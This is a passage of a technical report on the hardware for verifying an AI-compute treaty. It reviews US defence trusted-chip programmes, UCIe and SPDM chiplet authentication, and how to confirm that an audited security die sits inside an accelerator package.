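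In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communications, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies' *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the Trusted Foundry programme in 2004 and later signed a ten-year contract with IBM. The programme accredits chip factories and other suppliers, such as mask makers and packaging companies. A rule in 2018 Defense Department slides by Shanahan requires custom chips designed only for the department to come from accredited suppliers.

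But a trusted factory can change hands. In 2015 IBM transferred its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, then owned by an Abu Dhabi government fund. That October, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, described future access to trusted chips as uncertain. The arrangement survived, and GlobalFoundries has since won the third ten-year contract in the series, worth $3.1 billion, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract*. The Defense Microelectronics Activity, which runs the programme, still advertises it on its *Trusted Supplier Program* page.

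Access to the newest technology was a bigger problem. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) reports that the department's director for modernisation research told an industry forum in May 2020 that the trusted foundry model had failed. The department would instead buy advanced custom chips from commercial factories and assume each was unsafe until checked. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) found that Trusted Foundry had limited the department's choice of partners.

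The new approach, called quantifiable assurance, has three steps. Analysts quantify the threats to a chip, the weapons programme plans countermeasures and justifies the remaining risk, and an evaluator checks the work of both. Victoria Coleman explains in Aviation Today's *Mitigating Risks in the Commercial Microelectronics Supply Chain* (2023) that the approach covers a chip's whole life, whereas Trusted Foundry covers only its manufacture.

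A law required new security standards by 1 January 2021, but the Department of Defense (DoD) began the transition only in July 2020 and missed the deadline. It wanted the NSA to jointly lead the work and analyse threats, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. The laboratories that were supposed to help also had too little capacity. In April 2022 a senior official told the DoD Inspector General that nobody could plan the transition until there was proof that the method gave enough protection.

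### Splitting a design between factories

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, took another approach, split manufacturing, in its Trusted Integrated Chips programme, announced in 2011. Factories make a chip's transistors first and then add layers of wiring on top. In split manufacturing, an advanced foreign factory makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted domestic factory adds the rest. The foreign factory never receives the complete circuit, so it can't easily copy the design or work out where to put a Trojan.

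Williams and colleagues describe a version for multi-die packages. The interposer hides the wiring between the chiplets from the factories that make them, and an active interposer can also hold some of the logic.

This protection depends on keeping part of the design secret from the foreign factory. In a treaty, both states would need to see the whole design of the security die, and publishing it would give that factory the missing layers. Splitting fabrication between a factory in each state would not help much either, because each factory could tamper with its own layers. Splitting it might still stop either state from secretly making extra dies, since neither could finish one alone.

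### SHIELD's die inside the package

SHIELD is the closest precedent because it placed a small, separately made die inside another company's package. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, launched the programme in February 2014 to deal with counterfeit parts. DARPA (2014) reported that investigators had, in the previous two years, linked more than a million suspect parts to known supply-chain compromises. Counterfeiters often take old chips from discarded equipment, alter them and sell them as new.

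Tracking each part from owner to owner was not practical. *SHIELD Supply Chain Assurance Technology* (Bernstein, Kane and Lantman, 2018) gives the example of an F-35 fighter component that changes hands 15 times before final installation. DARPA wanted a die that would stay with the part and identify it at any point in the supply chain. The die, or "dielet", was to be 100 micrometres square, contain a full encryption engine and tamper sensors, and cost less than one cent.

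Two teams developed dielets. SRI International's was 30 µm thick and made on TSMC's 28-nanometre process. The Northrop Grumman team's was 20 µm thick and made on a 14-nanometre process, according to the abstract of *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense (SHIELD) Using Small "Dielets"*. DARPA expected each dielet to contain up to 100,000 transistors and draw less than 50 microwatts.

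#### Reading the dielet

SRI's version worked as follows.

1. While the dielets were still on the wafer, SRI programmed a different 256-bit secret key into each one and stored a copy on a server.
2. An assembler placed the dielet in a small well in the host chip's package. SRI demonstrated this with an FPGA from Xilinx.
3. To check the part, someone held a radio probe close to the package. The probe's field powered the dielet, which had no battery.
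4. The server sent a challenge through a phone or tablet connected to the probe, and the dielet used its key to calculate the reply.
5. The server checked the reply and reported whether the part had passed. The whole process took one or two seconds, including internet delays.

In a later account in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics*, Serge Leef, who took over the programme from Kerry Bernstein, describes a PUF identity instead of a programmed key.

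The radio link is useful for a treaty because the reply does not pass through the host chip, so a malicious compute die could not change or block it. Huffmire and colleagues wanted the same independence for their control plane. However, an accelerator sits beneath a metal lid and a cooling plate, which would probably block the radio field. The dielet would have to be near the edge of the package, or the designers would have to leave a gap in the metal.

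SRI's dielets share their keys with a server, so whoever controls the server can imitate any dielet. This doesn't matter when one buyer owns the server and wants honest answers, but it would be a problem between rival states. Under a treaty, each dielet could instead hold two secret keys, one from each state, so that neither state could forge replies that the other checks. A public-key signature would be better for settling disputes because anyone could verify the same reply, but it would need a larger circuit.

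#### Sensing without power

The dielet had no power while it sat on a shelf, so its sensors had to record tampering by physically changing. DARPA's *Supply Chain Hardware Integrity for Electronics Defense* lists attempts to image the chip, open its package or remove it from a circuit board. Leef mentions heat, light and X-rays. The dielet was also fragile, so that trying to remove it from the package would probably break it.

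The temperature sensor is the best documented. RFID Journal's *DOD Sees Tiny RFID Chip as a Way to Verify Electronics* (2016) describes a thin film, under development at Sandia, whose electrical resistance would change after exposure to at least 220°C. A chip normally gets that hot when someone solders it to a board, so a second exposure would suggest that someone had removed and reused it.

For a security die, inspectors would need to take a baseline reading after the last soldering step, and the host would need a way to report legitimate repairs. An attacker who ground the package open slowly and kept it cool would not trigger this sensor.

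#### The one-cent target

Northrop Grumman expected to get 3.5 million dielets from one 300-millimetre wafer. The wafer's area could hold about 7 million, but roughly half would be lost, mostly to the gaps needed for cutting the dielets apart. At one cent each, the 3.5 million would bring in $35,000, which would also have to cover programming, handling and testing. Handling was hard enough that DARPA-funded researchers made dummy dielets to practise cutting, sorting and placing them.

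The evidence is mixed on whether SHIELD reached its target of one cent per dielet. In January 2019, Leef still described one cent as a target in Route Fifty's *Can DARPA secure the electronics supply chain?* (2019). He told AFCEA that the dielet cost less than a penny, compared with at least 25 cents for existing security devices, but an estimate for a prototype may not hold in mass production.

The states in a treaty could spend far more on each die than SHIELD's cost target. One per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator is $300, which is 30,000 times that target. The states could therefore use larger dies and older processes, which would make the audit easier.

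SRI's 28-nanometre circuit would occupy about 0.22 square millimetres on a 130-nanometre process if its area grew with the square of the feature size (illustrative). Scanning it at the smart-card rate would take about two hours. A die that could only identify itself would therefore be easy to audit, and most of the silicon in a treaty die would go to monitoring or controlling the accelerator.

#### Whether anyone adopted it

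Northrop Grumman's plan from 2016 had three phases:

- basic technology and a first demonstration by July 2016
- a working dielet and 1,000 samples by January 2018
- trials with equipment makers, including deliberately inserted counterfeits, by January 2019

Full production could then begin in 2019. In January of that year, Leef was still testing two prototype dielets.

He told AFCEA that SHIELD had reached technology readiness level 6, which means a prototype has worked in realistic conditions, and that DARPA was looking for organisations to take it further. A large defence contractor and a major new weapons programme were possible users, and some chip companies were discussing licences. DARPA's programme page now lists SHIELD as complete but names no customer. There is published evidence that SHIELD was demonstrated successfully, but not that it was widely used.

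Installing the dielet in the package may have been an obstacle. Scientific American described a plan in which the chip's manufacturer would install it. SRI later proposed that manufacturers send finished products to a separate facility, which would add the dielets and send the products back. This would give an outside party control over installation, but it would add shipping for parts that may cost only a few dollars. The added shipping would matter less for an accelerator, but a wired security die has to be installed before the package is complete.

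Software from DARPA's next programme, Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon, would help designers build security features directly into their own chips. In effect, DARPA moved from a separate security die towards a block on the main die, which makes sense for a buyer that trusts the chip's designer and mainly worries about outsiders.

SHIELD's dielet also had a much simpler job than a treaty verification chiplet would have. It identified its package but did not monitor or control the host chip, so a genuine chip containing a Trojan would have passed the test. SHIELD therefore supports the idea of putting a separately made die in someone else's package and reading it independently, but it offers no evidence that such a die could measure or stop a training run.

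### Chiplet standards and domestic packaging

DARPA's CHIPS programme (Common Heterogeneous Integration and IP Reuse Strategies) dealt with how dies from different suppliers connect. According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the programme aimed to develop design tools and standard interfaces that would let the Defense Department combine commercial chiplets with its own. Reusing chiplets would spread their design cost over several weapons and reduce the department's dependence on a few domestic factories. The programme received $8 million in fiscal year 2016 and $28.5 million in 2017, and DARPA requested $28 million for 2018.

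Interface standards were due in 2017 and complete demonstration circuits in 2018, including some that mixed commercial and defence designs. Intel's AIB, one of the interfaces from this period, sends data between dies through microbumps. The industry has since converged on UCIe, but Vashistha and colleagues found that its first version left package-wide security policy to the designer. A standard interface would let a security die work with several accelerators, but the states would still have to decide which messages the die should accept.

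SHIP (State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging) gave defence contractors access to advanced commercial packaging in the United States. In 2020 the Defense Department chose Intel for digital packages and Qorvo for radio-frequency ones, and Intel delivered its first prototypes to BAE Systems in 2023. The programme is a useful precedent because the customer supplied some of the dies and a commercial company assembled them. But the Defense Department chose companies bound by its own country's laws, which would not give a foreign state a reason to trust them.

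DARPA is building a packaging centre in Austin, Texas, under its Next-Generation Microelectronics Manufacturing programme. According to I-Connect007's *Defense Speak Interpreted*, the centre was about 12 months into a 30-month set-up period in 2025, so on that schedule it should be ready around the end of 2026. The next phase will build 3D prototypes. A centre like this could test whether a stacked security die works, but a treaty would need a similar facility that inspectors from both states could enter.

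### From one buyer to two rivals

The defence methods differ in how much they depend on having a single buyer.

| Method | Suitable for a treaty? | What would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Accredited factories | Not as proof | Inspectors from both states would have to watch production |
| Split manufacturing | Mostly not | The method needs secrecy, but the states need an open design |
| Measured assurance | Partly | Both states would have to see the evidence and accept the remaining risk |
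| A tag inside the package | Yes, for identification | Neither state could hold keys that let it forge the other's evidence |
| Standard interfaces and commercial assembly | Yes | Both states would have to supervise the assembler |

The US Department of Defense's Trusted Foundry programme may be more useful for a treaty than its reputation suggests. The department wanted newer chips than its accredited factories could make, but a small security die does not need the newest process. IBM's sale of its factories suggests that any agreement on a factory should also cover a change of owner.

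Measured assurance treats every chip as suspect, which is a better starting assumption for a treaty. But it is hard to decide how much evidence is enough. Within one government, a weapons programme can justify the remaining risk and an official can accept it. Two rivals would have to agree on that risk, and neither is likely to share the intelligence behind its threat estimate. They could more easily agree on tests that both can repeat, such as imaging a fixed number of dies.

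Even those tests need information that factories normally keep secret. Bernstein (2017), in *Our Annapurna*, points out that a factory uses proprietary software to alter the layout it receives, changing the shapes to correct for distortion during printing and adding filler to keep the layers even. Inspectors who compare the masks with the agreed layout will therefore find many differences even if nobody has tampered with the chip. The factory would have to disclose its changes, or the states would have to rely on images of the finished dies and agree beforehand on which differences are harmless.

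A treaty would need more dies than the defence programmes did, and the larger volume would be harder to audit than to manufacture. As an illustration, security dies for 4 million accelerators, at 4 square millimetres each, would fit on roughly 250 wafers, a small order for a commercial factory. But the Defense Department struggled to find enough laboratory capacity for its own chips, and a treaty would need two sets of laboratories, each able to examine thousands of dies.

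Custody should be easier than it was for defence parts, because inspectors would have far fewer transfers to watch than the 15 in the F-35 example. Bernstein and colleagues also suggest attaching dielets to masks and wafers and reading them at each transfer. The states could track the masks for the security die the same way, although the dielets would show only that the right mask had arrived, not that it contained the right circuit.

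In treaty verification, the owner of the equipment may be the one trying to cheat, which is the hardest change from these defence programmes. A defence contractor that checks a SHIELD tag wants to find counterfeits, and DARPA only had to make counterfeiting unprofitable. Bernstein therefore advised security researchers to consider what an attack really costs and to stop working on unlikely, hypothetical attacks. He estimated that one recent supply-chain attack took less than 1.2 person-years of work, compared with about 1,000 to design a high-performance processor.

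That advice is sensible for catching counterfeiters, but a host state could afford far more expensive attacks. A tamper sensor good enough for SHIELD could therefore fail in a treaty, so the states should let their own specialists attack finished packages before relying on the sensor.

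## Identity and secure messages between dies

SHIELD's dielet only had to identify itself to a radio probe, but a wired security die exchanges messages with both the verifying state and the compute die. The verifying state wants proof that a report came from a genuine security die, and the compute die needs firmware, keys and permission to run. An attacker who could imitate either die, or alter the messages between them, could open a gate without a licence or get the security die to sign a false report.

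These messages need protection even inside a package. The UCIe Consortium's tutorial *Software Manageability & Security* (2023) points out that opening a package exposes the wires between the dies. An attacker who knows exactly where those wires are can more easily intercept messages or disturb them with electromagnetic pulses. The tutorial therefore requires secret keys to be encrypted whenever they travel between dies.

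### From power-up to a protected session

SPDM, a standard from the industry body DMTF, covers most of the steps. One component sends requests and the other responds. If the security die sends the requests, the sequence would run as follows.

1. **Power-up.** The security die starts from code built into its silicon and checks the signature on the rest of its firmware. Most of the compute die waits in reset, while the link circuits on both dies test the wires between them and agree on a speed.
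2. **Discovery.** The security die finds out which other dies are present and what each supports. The two sides agree on a version of SPDM and a set of cryptographic algorithms.
3. **Certificate exchange.** The compute die sends a certificate, which contains its public key and its maker's signature. The security die checks the signature against a root key that it already holds.
4. **Challenge and response.** The security die sends a nonce. The compute die signs it, together with a record of the earlier messages, using its private key. As with a licence, the nonce makes an old answer useless.
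5. **Firmware measurement.** The compute die sends signed hashes of its firmware and settings, and the security die compares them with an approved list.
6. **Session keys.** Each die generates a temporary key pair and sends the public half to the other. Both can then calculate the same secret, from which they derive the keys for the session. The compute die signs this exchange so that nobody in the middle can substitute a different key.
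7. **Periodic re-check.** The dies replace the session keys from time to time, and the security die asks for new measurements. If an answer is wrong or missing, the security die records the failure or closes a gate.

SPDM always lets the requester verify the responder's identity, but the reverse check is optional. A treaty design should require both checks. Otherwise the host could not be sure that its compute die was communicating with the agreed security die rather than an impostor built to steal session keys.

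The states also have to decide who signs the certificates. SPDM allows a component to hold up to eight certificate chains, so each state could certify the same security die separately. The die would generate its private key internally, and neither state would know the key. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the certified key belongs to the die in the package.

The compute die's certificate gives the verifying state much less assurance. If the host's own industry makes the compute die, that industry can issue a valid certificate for any chip. The measurements in step 5 have a similar weakness, because the compute die calculates the hashes itself. They work well for detecting firmware that an outsider has replaced, provided the chip computes the hashes correctly.

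The re-checks should come at random times, or the host could load forbidden firmware after one check and restore the approved version before the next. For example, if checks come every ten minutes on average, forbidden firmware that runs for an hour has about a 1 in 400 chance of going undetected. This again assumes that the compute die correctly reports which firmware it is running.

### What UCIe provides at each layer

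UCIe handles the first two steps well, but for most of its history it has left the others to chip designers.

| Layer | What UCIe defines | What the designer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Link start-up, repair of broken lanes, scrambling, a slow sideband channel | Protection against probing |
| Die-to-die adapter | Error checks, retransmission, negotiation of link settings | Detection of deliberate changes |
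| Protocol | Ways to carry PCIe, CXL (a related standard for processors and memory) or the designer's own protocol | Encryption, using the PCIe or CXL method or another |
| Management | Discovery, firmware loading, access control and, more recently, checks on each chiplet's state | Certificates, approved firmware lists and the rules for using them |

The scrambling and error check listed in the table do not protect against attackers, though they can look like security measures. Scrambling breaks up repetitive patterns that would cause electrical problems, and anyone with the standard can reverse it. The adapter's error check finds accidental errors, but an attacker who changes a message can recalculate the check value. A stacked security die would not have even the error check. Das Sharma explains in *UCIe 2.0 Specification* that the 3D version of the link drops both the check and retransmission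 to save space, because errors on such short connections are extremely rare.

Authentication between chiplets is optional in UCIe. The management features that support it were optional in version 2.0, and the UCIe Consortium also described them as optional when it announced version 3.0. In version 2.0, the only security defined for these features was access control, according to slides in the UCIe Consortium's *UCIe 2.0 Specification* (2024).

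The consortium's public descriptions of UCIe, up to version 4.0, do not list encryption of the main data link among its own features. A link that carries PCIe or CXL can use their optional Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE). *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes a further option that builds on IDE to let virtual machines use a device securely. A compute die that sends data to its neighbour in its maker's own format gets none of these protections automatically. Two chiplets can therefore comply with UCIe and still exchange all their data unencrypted, without checking each other's identity.

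#### The management network in version 2.0

Version 2.0, from August 2024, added a network for management messages that runs across all the chiplets in a package. One component, the management director, discovers the others, configures them and serves as the root of trust for management. A bridge connects the network to the rest of the system through PCIe or SMBus, a slow two-wire connection found on most circuit boards.

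The messages can share the main data link, use the sideband, or travel through a dedicated management port. The simplest such port takes four bumps and carries 800 megabits a second in each direction, which is plenty for the steps above. As an illustration, ignoring packet overheads, a 4-kilobyte set of certificates would take about 40 microseconds to send, and 10 megabytes of firmware would take about a tenth of a second.

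The states would have to specify which die is the director. The consortium's tutorial gives the main root of trust to an "anchor" die, which loads security policies into smaller roots of trust on the other dies. Making the compute die the anchor, the obvious choice in an accelerator, would be a mistake in a treaty design because the die under inspection would then supply the inspector's settings.

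Making the security die the director solves this but puts the host's model weights at risk, because the management network also reaches each chiplet's test and debug circuits, and a malicious director might read the weights through them. The host should be able to lock those circuits on the compute die permanently before the accelerator goes into service. Alternatively, the compute die could manage the ordinary chiplets, while the security die accepts no firmware or settings from it.

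#### What version 3.0 added

Version 3.0 followed in August 2025. Das Sharma (2025), in *Introducing the UCIe 3.0 Specification*, describes four additions that matter for a security die.

The first is early firmware download. Many chiplets need firmware before they can do anything, and giving each one its own flash memory would be wasteful. In the new procedure, the director obtains the firmware, starts the sideband network and sends each chiplet its first replaceable firmware. The chiplet waits for this firmware, then starts up and can request more. Simple hardware can handle the transfer without a processor. If the security die were the director, it could check the compute die's firmware before passing it on, which is how a firmware gate would work. The security die should load its own firmware independently.

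The sideband can also reach 100 millimetres instead of 25, so the director can have a direct wire to every chiplet in a large package, without routing messages through other dies. This helps if the security die has to check an HBM base die or a second compute die, because an untrusted compute die in between could delay or block the messages.

Priority messages can interrupt a long transfer on the sideband. A power warning, for example, might need to arrive within 1 to 10 microseconds and could otherwise wait behind a firmware download. A priority message takes at most 60 nanoseconds, including the interruption. It contains 23 bits of information, a 5-bit type code and a parity bit to catch errors. This leaves no room for a useful cryptographic tag, so a security die should not open a gate based on a priority message alone. It could use a priority message as an alert and follow it with a signed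 message.

The last addition is a set of shared wires for fast throttling and emergency shutdown. Chiplets from different makers tolerate different temperatures, and any of them may need to signal the rest. If one gets too hot, it signals on the throttle wire and all the chiplets slow down. If the temperature keeps rising, the shutdown signal makes the power source cut the supply.

Any connected chiplet can pull a shared wire of this kind low, and the others cannot tell which one did it. The host might reasonably fear that a security die would pull the shutdown wire low as sabotage or as a sanction. A die that only reports could be built to read the two wires but not drive them. Auditors could confirm this from the images, because the transistor that pulls each wire low would be missing.

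#### Checking a chiplet's state

The UCIe Consortium has since added some authentication of its own. Its *Specifications* page describes an engineering change notice that gives each chiplet a Chiplet Trust Agent, a small protected block for security functions. A Security Director elsewhere in the package derives a shared key with each agent. It then uses Trusted Reporting of Chiplet State (TRoCS) to verify, at start-up and during operation, that each chiplet is in the expected state.

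UCIe 4.0 includes TRoCS and adds management channels that detect unauthorised changes to messages. The consortium released it in November 2026, according to TechPowerUp's *UCIe Consortium Advances from Chiplet Connectivity to System-Level Integration with UCIe 4.0*. Detecting changes does not hide a message's contents, so secret keys would still need encryption.

TRoCS relies on shared keys and hashes instead of public-key signatures. This fits one of the consortium's early aims, to avoid complex protocols that need a processor in every chiplet. But it has the same drawback as SHIELD's shared keys, because the Security Director could forge a chiplet's answers. The security die can use a TRoCS check to confirm that it is connected to the right compute die, but reports that leave the package should carry public-key signatures.

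The same change notice standardises control over test and debug access and defines standard stages in a chiplet's life: manufacturing, integration, field operation, failure analysis and end of life. Failure analysis is the risky stage for a treaty because engineers normally need deeper access to a broken chip. A host could claim that a working security die was faulty to gain access to its test circuits. The die should therefore erase its keys before entering that stage and never be able to return to field operation.

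#### Carrying SPDM over the link

SPDM defines the messages but relies on another protocol to carry them. Between components on a circuit board, this is often MCTP, a transport protocol for management messages, and DMTF has a specification for sending SPDM over it. However, there is no standard way to send MCTP over UCIe.

DMTF and the UCIe Consortium agreed to write a specification for carrying MCTP over the UCIe sideband (DMTF, 2023). The targets were the first half of 2024 for MCTP 1.x and the second half for MCTP 2.0, but neither specification appears to have been published. Das Sharma's 2025 slides mention MCTP as one way for a chiplet to fetch further firmware, so designers evidently still expect to use MCTP.

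If a link carries PCIe, the dies can exchange SPDM messages the way ordinary PCIe devices do. For other links, the designer can put SPDM inside a vendor-specific management message. Two states could easily agree on and publish such a format, but every accelerator maker would then have to support it.

### One checker or several

One die in a package can authenticate all the others, or several dies can share the job. The published designs are mostly meant to catch counterfeits among the chiplets, which the company assembling the package may have bought from many suppliers.

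*SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) uses multi-party computation, which lets several parties calculate a result from their secrets without revealing them to one another. A chiplet can therefore prove its identity without disclosing its secret signature. However, one integrator chiplet makes the final decision, so compromising it defeats the whole system.

The same researchers removed that weakness later in the year with *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025), in which several integrator chiplets first authenticate each other and then jointly authenticate the rest. Each chiplet has a signature, ideally from a PUF, and sends only a hash that depends on the signature and a fresh nonce. Each integrator holds only part of the information needed to check that hash. If a chiplet fails, different integrators test it again over different wires. Failure on every route suggests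 that the chiplet is at fault, while failure on only some routes suggests a wiring fault.

The table includes three earlier designs. Their figures, and the criticisms of them, come from the AuthenTree paper.

| Design | Failure it addresses | Area | Time | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATE-SiP | Unauthenticated access through the test port | Not reported | Not reported | Interception of messages |
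| SECT-HI | Exposure of test data | 5.11 mm² | 280 ms | Covers only testing |
| PQC-HI | Forgery with a future quantum computer | 76,999 FPGA logic cells | 1–10 ms | High cost, and open to probing |
| SAFE-SiP | Disclosure of chiplet signatures | 0.0996 mm² | About 1 µs | One integrator decides |
| AuthenTree | Dependence on one integrator | 0.0071 mm² | Under 1 µs | Collusion between integrators |

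AuthenTree added 0.48 to 2.02 per cent to the area of five test designs and 0.13 to 1.83 per cent to their power. SAFE-SiP had added up to 34 per cent to power. These are estimates from design software for a 14-nanometre process, not measurements from a finished chip. The added area would be negligible on a compute die. On a 130-nanometre security die, it might be about 0.6 square millimetres, or 15 per cent of the 4-square-millimetre die assumed earlier. This illustrative figure assumes that the area grows with the square of the feature size.

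Much of AuthenTree's saving comes from performing fewer functions than PQC-HI. AuthenTree needs only a hashing circuit, whereas PQC-HI performs public-key operations. The version of PQC-HI that only exchanges keys takes 1,842 logic cells, hardly more than AuthenTree's 1,740. AuthenTree doesn't produce signatures that an outside inspector could verify, so a treaty package would still need public-key circuits for its reports.

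The security evidence is thin as well. Tashdid and colleagues removed an integrator's contribution or flipped bits in a signature, and found that about half the bits of the hash changed. Any sound hash function does this, so the result does not rule out a dishonest integrator fooling the others. Their results also suggest that an integrator could block authentication by refusing to take part, at least until the package tried another group.

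Spreading the decision would probably make things worse in an accelerator whose compute dies all come from the host's industry, because the host would control most of the votes if those dies served as integrators. Tashdid and colleagues object that a dedicated security chiplet is a single point of trust, but this can be an advantage under a treaty because the audit can concentrate on that one chiplet. States that want to avoid relying on a single die should use one security die from each bloc instead of giving the compute dies a vote.

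Commercial practice seems to be settling on a central authority combined with chiplets that can each prove their own identity. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Chiplet-Based Platforms* describes such a system, and UCIe's Security Director and trust agents follow the same pattern. The security block in each chiplet has to be small. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Cyber Threats Multiply With Commercial Chiplets*, an engineer warns that a full root of trust in every chiplet may be unrealistic unless all the chiplets are fairly large.

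### Certifying chiplet systems

UCIe specifies how chiplets can communicate securely, but a buyer also needs some assurance that a product does so correctly. A protection profile, which is a standard list of threats and security requirements for a type of product, is one way to provide this assurance. Laboratories can test products against the profile under the international Common Criteria scheme.

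The security company Secure-IC, part of Cadence, offers a protection profile for chiplet systems for download. ICCC's *A Protection Profile for Chiplet Systems* (2026), the abstract of a talk scheduled for September 2026 at the Common Criteria conference, divides the threats into supply-chain threats and physical attacks between chiplets. The physical attacks are more serious if the interposer is active.

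Most of the comments on the draft asked its writers to justify particular requirements. The writers eventually reached agreement by defining five tasks that a chiplet system must perform securely: provisioning, transfer of ownership, debugging, secure start-up and remote attestation. They could then work out what needed protection in each task, and from whom.

All five arise in a treaty, but a normal buyer expects full control after the transfer, whereas a host state would own the accelerator while the verifying state kept lasting rights over one die inside it. The states would have to add rules for this shared control. Each state could run the profile's tests in its own laboratory, as with imaging the dies.

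The Open Compute Project, which develops shared designs for data centres, is working on compatibility. In October 2025 it announced the Foundation Chiplet System Architecture (Open Compute Project, 2025). An Arm-led group contributed this vendor-neutral specification, which builds on Arm's own chiplet architecture. The project's security group also has a specification for attestation in servers, which sets requirements for SPDM support and for what a device should measure and when. A security die that followed the attestation specification could report through the same software that data centres use for other hardware.

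### What a valid certificate proves

Passing a challenge proves only that something with access to the right private key produced the answer. The circuits around the key may still contain a Trojan, just as a root of trust may. Tashdid and colleagues exclude hidden Trojans from AuthenTree's scope and leave them to other kinds of testing. The verifying state can use the certificate to track which compute die is in which package, but not as evidence of what that die computes.

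## Confirming after assembly that the audited die is inside

In a finished accelerator, the security die sits under a metal lid, joined to parts whose manufacture the inspector did not watch. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes the general problem as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. Someone can swap a chip after it has passed every test but before it goes into service.

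The verifying state needs evidence for three claims:

- A die from the audited batch is answering.
- That die is inside this package.
- The compute die, the external links and the control wires connect to it as the design specifies.

A cryptographic challenge can show that the die is genuine, but not that it is inside the package or that the accelerator's links run through it. A host could pass the challenge with the genuine die in the next room, connected by a cable. It could also pass by soldering the die into the package and routing the links around it.

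The table lists the methods roughly in the order that inspectors would use them. The times are illustrative.

| Method | Finest detail | Time per package | What it can miss | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to an enrolled key | One die's identity | Under a second | A die answering from elsewhere, or a bypass | None |
| Watching assembly | Whole dies | The whole production run | A swap inside a closed machine | Assembly methods |
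| Infrared, before the lid goes on | About 1 µm | A few minutes | Fine wiring and transistors | Layout of any die in view |
| Acoustic scan | Tens of micrometres | About 8 minutes | Wrong circuits with sound joints | Little |
| X-ray tomography | About 1 µm | About 2 hours around a small die | The interposer's finest wires | Package layout |
| Electrical fingerprint | Small changes in delay or impedance | Seconds | Anything already there at the first reading | Little |
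| Teardown | Single transistors | Several days | Changes in packages left intact | Potentially the whole compute die |

### Enrolling the dies before assembly

Enrolment records something that only one particular die can produce. Inspectors power up each loose die through test needles. If the die has a PUF, they can send it a list of challenges and store the responses. Alternatively, the die can turn its PUF output into a private key and give the inspectors the matching public key.

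PUF readings vary slightly from one attempt to the next. Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman (*InterPUF*, 2026) simulated five chips and found that repeated readings of one chip differed in about 1.9 per cent of their bits, while readings from different chips differed in about 46 per cent. In a 256-bit response, those differences are about 5 bits and 119 bits. An inspector who accepted up to 40 wrong bits would almost never confuse two dies or reject the right one.

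Inspectors can use each stored response only once, because the host can record it, and they must keep the list of responses secret. A public key avoids both problems and is the better choice for a treaty, but the die then needs an error-correction circuit to produce exactly the same private key every time. Inspectors should enrol the dies before drawing the sample for destructive imaging, then remove the destroyed dies from the register.

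Edwards reports that Tehranipoor has also proposed building an odometer into each chiplet to record whether anyone has activated it before and for how long it has run. A security die that arrived at the assembler with unexplained hours on its odometer would warrant closer inspection.

#### The iTrustlet protocol

*Lightweight Authenticated Integration and In-Field Secure Operation of System-in-Package* (Ewert, Neskovic et al., 2025) describes how to use this kind of identity during assembly. Its iTrustlet circuit combines a PUF with authenticated encryption, such as AES-GCM. During integration, an ordinary root of trust works with the iTrustlets to confirm that nobody has altered or replaced the chiplets, and the process leaves a traceable record of which chiplets went into the package. Once the package is in service, iTrustlet also protects updates to a hardware firewall's rules.

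The circuit added 0.49 per cent to the area and 1.2 per cent to the power of a custom chip. On an FPGA, the increases were 1.24 and 1.84 per cent respectively.

In a treaty package, the security die would have to be the root of trust. Like UCIe's TRoCS, the protocol could let it check whether the neighbouring die is the compute die that the manufacturer enrolled, but not whether that die is trustworthy.

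### Watching the assembly

According to *Challenges and novel approaches for the development of hardware related trustworthy electronics*, the vast majority of vendors trust their assembly contractors to build the hardware unaltered. Treaty inspectors would instead stay with the dies from the moment they broke the seals, and their most useful job might be counting the dies.

Each security die has its own registered key, so a package without a die can pass a key check only if a genuine die elsewhere responds for it. Suppose a shipment needs 10,000 packages and 1 per cent fail when the assembler attaches the security die. The assembler would use about 10,100 dies, and inspectors would have to recover or destroy the roughly 100 that were scrapped. If 100 working dies disappeared, they could later respond for 100 packages that contained none.

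Inspectors can also record which key belongs to which package. In Tashdid and colleagues' scheme, the assembly contractor's test equipment enrols the package, and a separate security module signs the log and confirms which tester enrolled the package. Two rival states could each attach their own module to the tester and keep their own log.

*GATE-SiP* (2024) warns that a malicious chiplet can block, alter or read test data meant for another chiplet, so the tester should use the security die's own external test contacts.

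Before the lid goes on, inspectors have a last chance to look at the die directly. A die soldered to an interposer usually has its wiring side down and its bare silicon back up. Silicon lets infrared light through at wavelengths of about 1.1 µm, and with an ordinary microscope lens this light can show details of about 1 µm. That resolution is enough to recognise the arrangement of the larger blocks on a 130-nanometre die, and so to notice a blank or completely different die, but it is too coarse to find a Trojan. The metal in any die stacked on top of the security die will block the view.

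### When the genuine die is somewhere else

The simplest way to cheat on the challenge is to relay it. A false die in the package sends the inspector's nonce to a genuine security die elsewhere, which signs it, and the false die returns the signature to the inspector. The nonce doesn't prevent this, because the relayed signature is new and valid.

While the packages are still in a shipment, the inspector has a cheap defence. The inspector puts a package on the verifying state's own test board, inside a metal box that blocks radio signals, and powers it from the inspector's own supply. If a valid answer comes back, the genuine die must be in the package, unless someone has extracted its key. The box does not help prove how the die is connected.

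Accelerators already running in a server can't easily go into a box, so inspectors would need other methods during later visits.

#### Timing the answer

A relay takes time, because no signal travels faster than light. Light covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, and the message has to go both ways, so each nanosecond of unexplained delay adds up to 15 centimetres to the possible distance of the genuine die.

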